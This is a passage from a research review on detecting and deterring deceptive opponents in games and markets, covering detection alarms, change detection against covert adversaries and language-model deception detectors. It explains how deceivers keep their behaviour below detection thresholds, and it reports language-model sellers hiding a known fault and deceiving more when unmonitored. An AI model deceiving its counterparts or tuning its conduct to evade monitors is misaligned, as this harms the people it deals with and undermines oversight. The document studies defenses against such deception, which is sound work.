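An agent at level 0 can't correctly model an opponent at level 1, because that opponent chooses its moves by simulating the agent, including how the agent will interpret each move. The agent's model of the opponent would have to include a complete model of the agent itself, which would have to include the opponent, and so on forever. For the same reason, an agent at any higher level can't correctly model an opponent one level above it.

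Reasoning one level deeper than an opponent can help an agent detect that it is being misled, although the opponent can also add a level. In *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018), a simple detector quickly recognized an opponent that switched among fixed strategies, but failed when the opponent switched to a strategy that reasoned about the detector. A detector that reasoned one level deeper recognized both. Each added level multiplies the computation required. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), an agent that considers M possible models at each of ℓ levels has to solve on the order of M^ℓ planning problems, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels.

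An agent can reach a wrong conclusion even when nobody is deceiving it, if the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes an agent that considers three possible rock-paper-scissors opponents, while its real opponent plays each move a third of the time. None of the three matches, but the agent gradually becomes certain that it faces the one who plays 20% rock, 40% paper and 40% scissors. It should then play scissors and expect to win 0.2 points a round, but it will average zero. The agent could notice this shortfall and conclude that the right opponent is not on its list.

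### An alarm for opponents that fit no model

Alon and colleagues turned this idea into a system called ℵ-IPOMDP. An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP) is a standard model of an agent that plans while unsure what other agents believe and want. The Hebrew letter ℵ (aleph) stands for opponents outside the agent's model.

They tested it mainly on an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has 1 unit and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks it faces one of three senders. One makes random offers. The other two are self-interested, so they start close to zero and raise their offers after a refusal. Refusing is useful against a self-interested sender but only wastes money against a random one, so a receiver who believes the offers are random should accept them all.

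The deceiver is a level-1 sender that exploits this. It opens with a generous offer, which a self-interested sender would rarely make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The deceiver then makes low offers for the rest of the game. These don't change the receiver's mind, because a random sender is exactly as likely to produce that sequence as any other. On average, the deceiver kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much the deceiver insisted on keeping.

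ℵ-IPOMDP adds the following steps to the receiver's ordinary reasoning:

1. For each sender on its list, the receiver simulates many games up to the current round and records the offers and its own total earnings.
2. It compresses the real sequence of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compares the result with the simulated sequences. A run of identical low offers compresses much more than a typical random sequence, so it fails the test.
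3. It checks whether its real earnings fall within the range that the simulations produced.
4. It permanently rules out any sender that fails either check. If none is left, it abandons its opponent model and refuses every offer from then on.

Refusing everything is a version of the grim trigger, a strategy of permanent retaliation. It also hurts the receiver, but it gives the sender a reason not to set off the alarm. In zero-sum games, the agent switches to the strategy with the best worst-case result.

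The deceivers in these tests knew exactly how the checks worked and planned around them. Even so, in the setting that Alon and colleagues highlight, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. This made the split more equal, but the receiver didn't necessarily earn more. Against the deceiver willing to keep as little as a tenth, some settings left the receiver's earnings roughly unchanged, and others cut them by more than half because the alarm ended the game early. The deceiver that wanted at least half would deal with the receiver only when the checks were lenient.

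In the zero-sum test, one player knew which of two payoff tables applied, and the other had to infer it from the first player's moves. The informed player could bluff successfully against a level-0 opponent, but a level-2 opponent recognized the bluff and won 2 points a round. With the ℵ checks, the informed player noticed that its opponent was behaving unlike any opponent in its model and went back to playing honestly, after which both players scored zero.

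### Staying below the threshold

The deceptive senders adapted to the checks by varying their offers enough to defeat the compression test and keeping the total just high enough to pass the earnings test. A rough calculation shows how little they can offer and still pass. A random sender offers 6 units over 12 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the receiver objects only to the lowest 10% of random senders' totals, the deceiver can pass by offering about 4.6 units. If the receiver objects to the lowest 30%, the deceiver has to offer about 5.4, but three in ten random senders will also fail. More of them will fail if the receiver checks after every round.

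If one of these false alarms occurs after round 4, the receiver refuses eight more offers that would have been worth 4 units on average. Alon and colleagues found that strict settings nearly ended the receiver's dealings with random senders. They also point out that a counterparty may be generous until a final betrayal, which the threat of retaliation can't deter.

### Tests for a strategy, and for a change of strategy

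Some detectors don't need a list of possible opponents. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) checks whether a player is following one particular strategy, such as the equilibrium mix. A chi-squared test compares how often the player chose each move with the strategy's frequencies. A runs test counts how often the player switched moves. This catches someone who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order, because that player's frequencies match the equilibrium mix even though an opponent could predict every move.

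Ganzfried applied the tests to 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors from each of 500 people and concluded that 39% were not playing randomly. The runs test alone flagged 168 of these 195 people. Uneven move frequencies take more rounds to detect. If a player chose rock with probability 50% and paper and scissors with probability 25% each, the chi-squared test would detect this only about half the time after 50 rounds and a little over 80% of the time after 100.

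The test is meant to keep an agent from trying to exploit an opponent that has no clear weakness. In Ganzfried's procedure, the agent applies the test once, after an opening phase, and starts exploiting any opponent that fails. A deceiver trying to bait the agent wants to look weak, so it can easily get around the test by failing on purpose. The test was not tried on an opponent that adapted to it.

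To catch the later switch, an agent needs a method for detecting change, of which the best known is CuSum, short for cumulative sum. For each new observation, the agent calculates how much more likely it would be under the changed behavior than under the old behavior, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The total never goes below zero, and the agent raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. Suppose that false alarms come once every γ observations on average. The average delay in detecting a real change is then approximately

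delay ≈ ln γ / D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new behavior differs from the old.

The detection delay is short if the deceiver's behavior changes abruptly. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) considers a deceiver that knows γ and uses it to choose a small enough change. The delay can then grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm, so a real alarm takes about as long as a false one. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) finds that the deceiver does the most total damage when the size of the change is proportional to 1/√γ.

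Suppose a supplier normally delivers 10% of orders late and then deliberately becomes less reliable. The table gives approximate results. For small changes, the formula above no longer holds, so the table uses a finer approximation.

| Average gap between false alarms | New rate of late deliveries | Delay before the alarm | Extra late deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 orders | 50% | 14 orders | 5 |
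| 1,000 orders | 13% | 240 orders | 7 |
| 10,000 orders | 50% | 18 orders | 7 |
| 10,000 orders | 11% | 2,300 orders | 23 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds little to the damage a clumsy supplier can do but triples the damage from a careful one. The calculation also overstates the agent's performance, because it assumes that the agent knows exactly what change to look for.

Detectors built for game-playing agents have similar weaknesses. The 2017 survey describes MDP-CL, which compares a recent model of the opponent with an older one, and DriftER, which monitors its own prediction errors. Both need the opponent to keep one strategy long enough for them to learn it, and neither accounts for an opponent that reasons about the agent. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), detection was less accurate when the opponent switched quickly, since the opponent might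 have switched again by the time the agent responded.

### Detectors built on current language models

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to spot deceivers in Avalon, a hidden-role game. In their version, two of the five players are secretly saboteurs. Each round, a small team goes on a quest, which fails if any member secretly plays a "fail" card. Saboteurs sometimes let a quest succeed to protect their cover. After each round, everyone discusses what happened, and one honest player, the Investigator, tries to name the saboteurs.

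Software set the outcomes of 250 games, and language models wrote the discussion, using 37 tactics that range from sharing evidence to outright lying. Language models also wrote the Investigator's reasoning, including what each strongly suspected player wants others to believe. Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25.

| Detector | Games in which it named exactly the two saboteurs, out of 25 |
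|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, same prompt without training | 12 |

Guessing at random would succeed in about four of the 25 games. With so few games, the small gaps near the top of the table may be due to chance, but it's impressive that such a small model kept up with Claude Opus 5.5. The training carried over only partly to 20 games that people had played. Every trained version was better than the untrained model at identifying saboteurs round by round, but the trained versions named exactly the right players at the end between 20% and 47% of the time, compared with 20% or 40% for the untrained model, depending on the prompt.

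These results are mostly about spotting deception in conversation, since quest outcomes alone identified both saboteurs in only 12 of the 250 games. The paper's title also mentions resistance to deception, but the experiments measure identification, not whether an agent that used the detector would do better. No saboteur adapted to the detector, and Saad and colleagues haven't tested it outside Avalon. Fixed tests can make a system look much more reliable than it is. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested language-model agents against security attacks. At most 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, but between 8.3% and 19.0% did when the attacker had 15 rounds to adapt.

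Detection may still be useful in bargaining. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes a monitor that checked for deception in sales where the seller knew about a transmission fault. It flagged between 83 and 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations, depending on the models, and all the seller models hid the fault when revealing it would have hurt their chances. Sellers got higher prices when they weren't monitored. However, we can't tell from these counts how many flags were correct, and a seller who hides a fault misleads through what it says rather than through its offers.

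Better memory is likely to help both deceptive agents and the agents they target. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model poker agents developed sophisticated models of their opponents only when they had persistent memory, and only those agents used such models to deceive.

### Most alarms can be false

An Avalon investigator knows that exactly two of the other four players are saboteurs. In ordinary commerce, most counterparties are honest, so an alarm is much less reliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 counterparties (5%) are deceivers, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of honest partners. It flags 45 deceivers and 95 of the 950 honest partners, so only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32%, are correct. If deceivers learn to evade the detector and it catches only half of them, the figure falls to 21%.

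The agent also has to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole relationship, not just in each round. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in each round, it will flag about 65% of honest partners at least once in ten rounds.

The trust game from earlier shows what an agent should do with an alarm that is right 32% of the time. An investor makes 30 a round with an honest trustee, 20 by keeping its money, and nothing when the trustee keeps everything. Deceptive trustees behave honestly until the last three of ten rounds. Suppose the alarm comes after round 5.

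| Investor's response | Gain if the trustee is a deceiver | Loss if the trustee is honest | Net result over 140 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop investing immediately | 40 | 50 | −2,950 |
| Stop investing only for the last three rounds | 60 | 30 | −150 |

Stopping immediately is better than ignoring the alarm only if the alarm is at least 56% likely to be right. It also costs each wrongly accused trustee 150 units, which the table leaves out, and the trustee may take its business elsewhere. Stopping only for the last three rounds is better than ignoring the alarm if the alarm is at least 33% likely to be right. The threshold is lower because the investor keeps the profits of the honest phase and withdraws only when a betrayal would hurt, though in practice it would have to guess when that is.

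A second alarm of the same quality would raise the chance that the trustee is a deceiver to 81%, and withdrawing for the last three rounds would then be well worth it. That figure assumes the two alarms are independent. Running a similar test on the same moves adds little, and a deceiver that knows about both tests can prepare for both.

### Defenses that need no detection

An agent can also make deception unprofitable without identifying the deceiver. Low-swap-regret learning, the payoff guarantees for zero-sum games, and general prompt rules drawn from past attacks all work this way. Other defenses change what the agent accepts as evidence or how much it has at stake.

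The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling implies that an agent should give more weight to a signal if it costs a deceiver more than it costs an honest party. A large cost isn't enough if it is the same for both. For example, returning half the money in the trust game costs every trustee 30 units, so it reveals little about what the trustee will do later. A deposit that a seller loses if the goods are faulty is more informative. Suppose that an honest seller's goods are faulty 2% of the time and a deceiver's 50%, and that winning the buyer's trust is worth 10 to either. A deposit of 50 costs the honest seller 1 on average and the deceiver 25, so only the honest seller would offer it.

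The best evidence for this approach comes from Lei and colleagues' simulated market, where optional deposits of this kind sharply reduced deceptive sales. However, the sellers in that market had not learned to get around the system.

An agent can cap what an opponent gains from a betrayal by limiting the stake in each round. The bait in the first rock-paper-scissors example lost money at even stakes, so an agent that refused to raise them would have removed one of the two ways to make it profitable. But the agent must also turn down large deals with honest partners. No experiment seems to have tested stake limits by themselves on language-model agents, whether or not the opponent adapts.

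With escrow, a third party holds the payment until the buyer has checked the goods. A binding contract could require a trustee to return half the money, which would rule out a betrayal in the last round. There also seem to be no direct tests of such arrangements with adaptive agents, though the deposits in Lei and colleagues' market come closest. Escrow depends on a promise that someone can verify. A seller who pretends to care about the delivery date breaks no promise, so they would still collect the payment.

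The defender with one guard and two targets can protect itself by committing to a policy in advance. Suppose it announces that if an attacker appears to value A and B equally, it will guard A 50% of the time and B 49%, and leave the guard idle the other 1%. To keep up the pretense, an attacker must now attack B, the slightly easier target, and gains about 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by behaving truthfully. A milder pretense might still benefit the attacker, so Gan and colleagues developed an efficient method for finding the best policy for a given list of attacker types. In randomly generated games, their policies did significantly better than policies that ignored manipulation.

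This defense does account for an attacker that adapts, since the attacker knows the policy and imitates whichever type is most profitable. But Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker never stops imitating the type it chose. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) adds that finding the best policy seems very difficult if the attacker can imitate any preferences, not just those on a limited list.

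Finally, an agent can hide what it wants and how it learns. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study an optimizer that knows the learner uses some no-regret rule, but not which one, and doesn't know the learner's payoffs. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the optimizer uses, even an adaptive one, some no-regret learner will keep it well below its Stackelberg payoff in one of the two games.

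Secrecy protects a learner much less once the optimizer knows part of the learning rule. Zhang and colleagues show that the optimizer can experiment for a small fraction of the game and estimate the learner's payoffs well enough to steer the learner for the rest. They prove this for learners that have two actions and improve their payoff at every step, and for a common family of learning rules with known step sizes. Most existing no-regret rules behave similarly to one of these cases.
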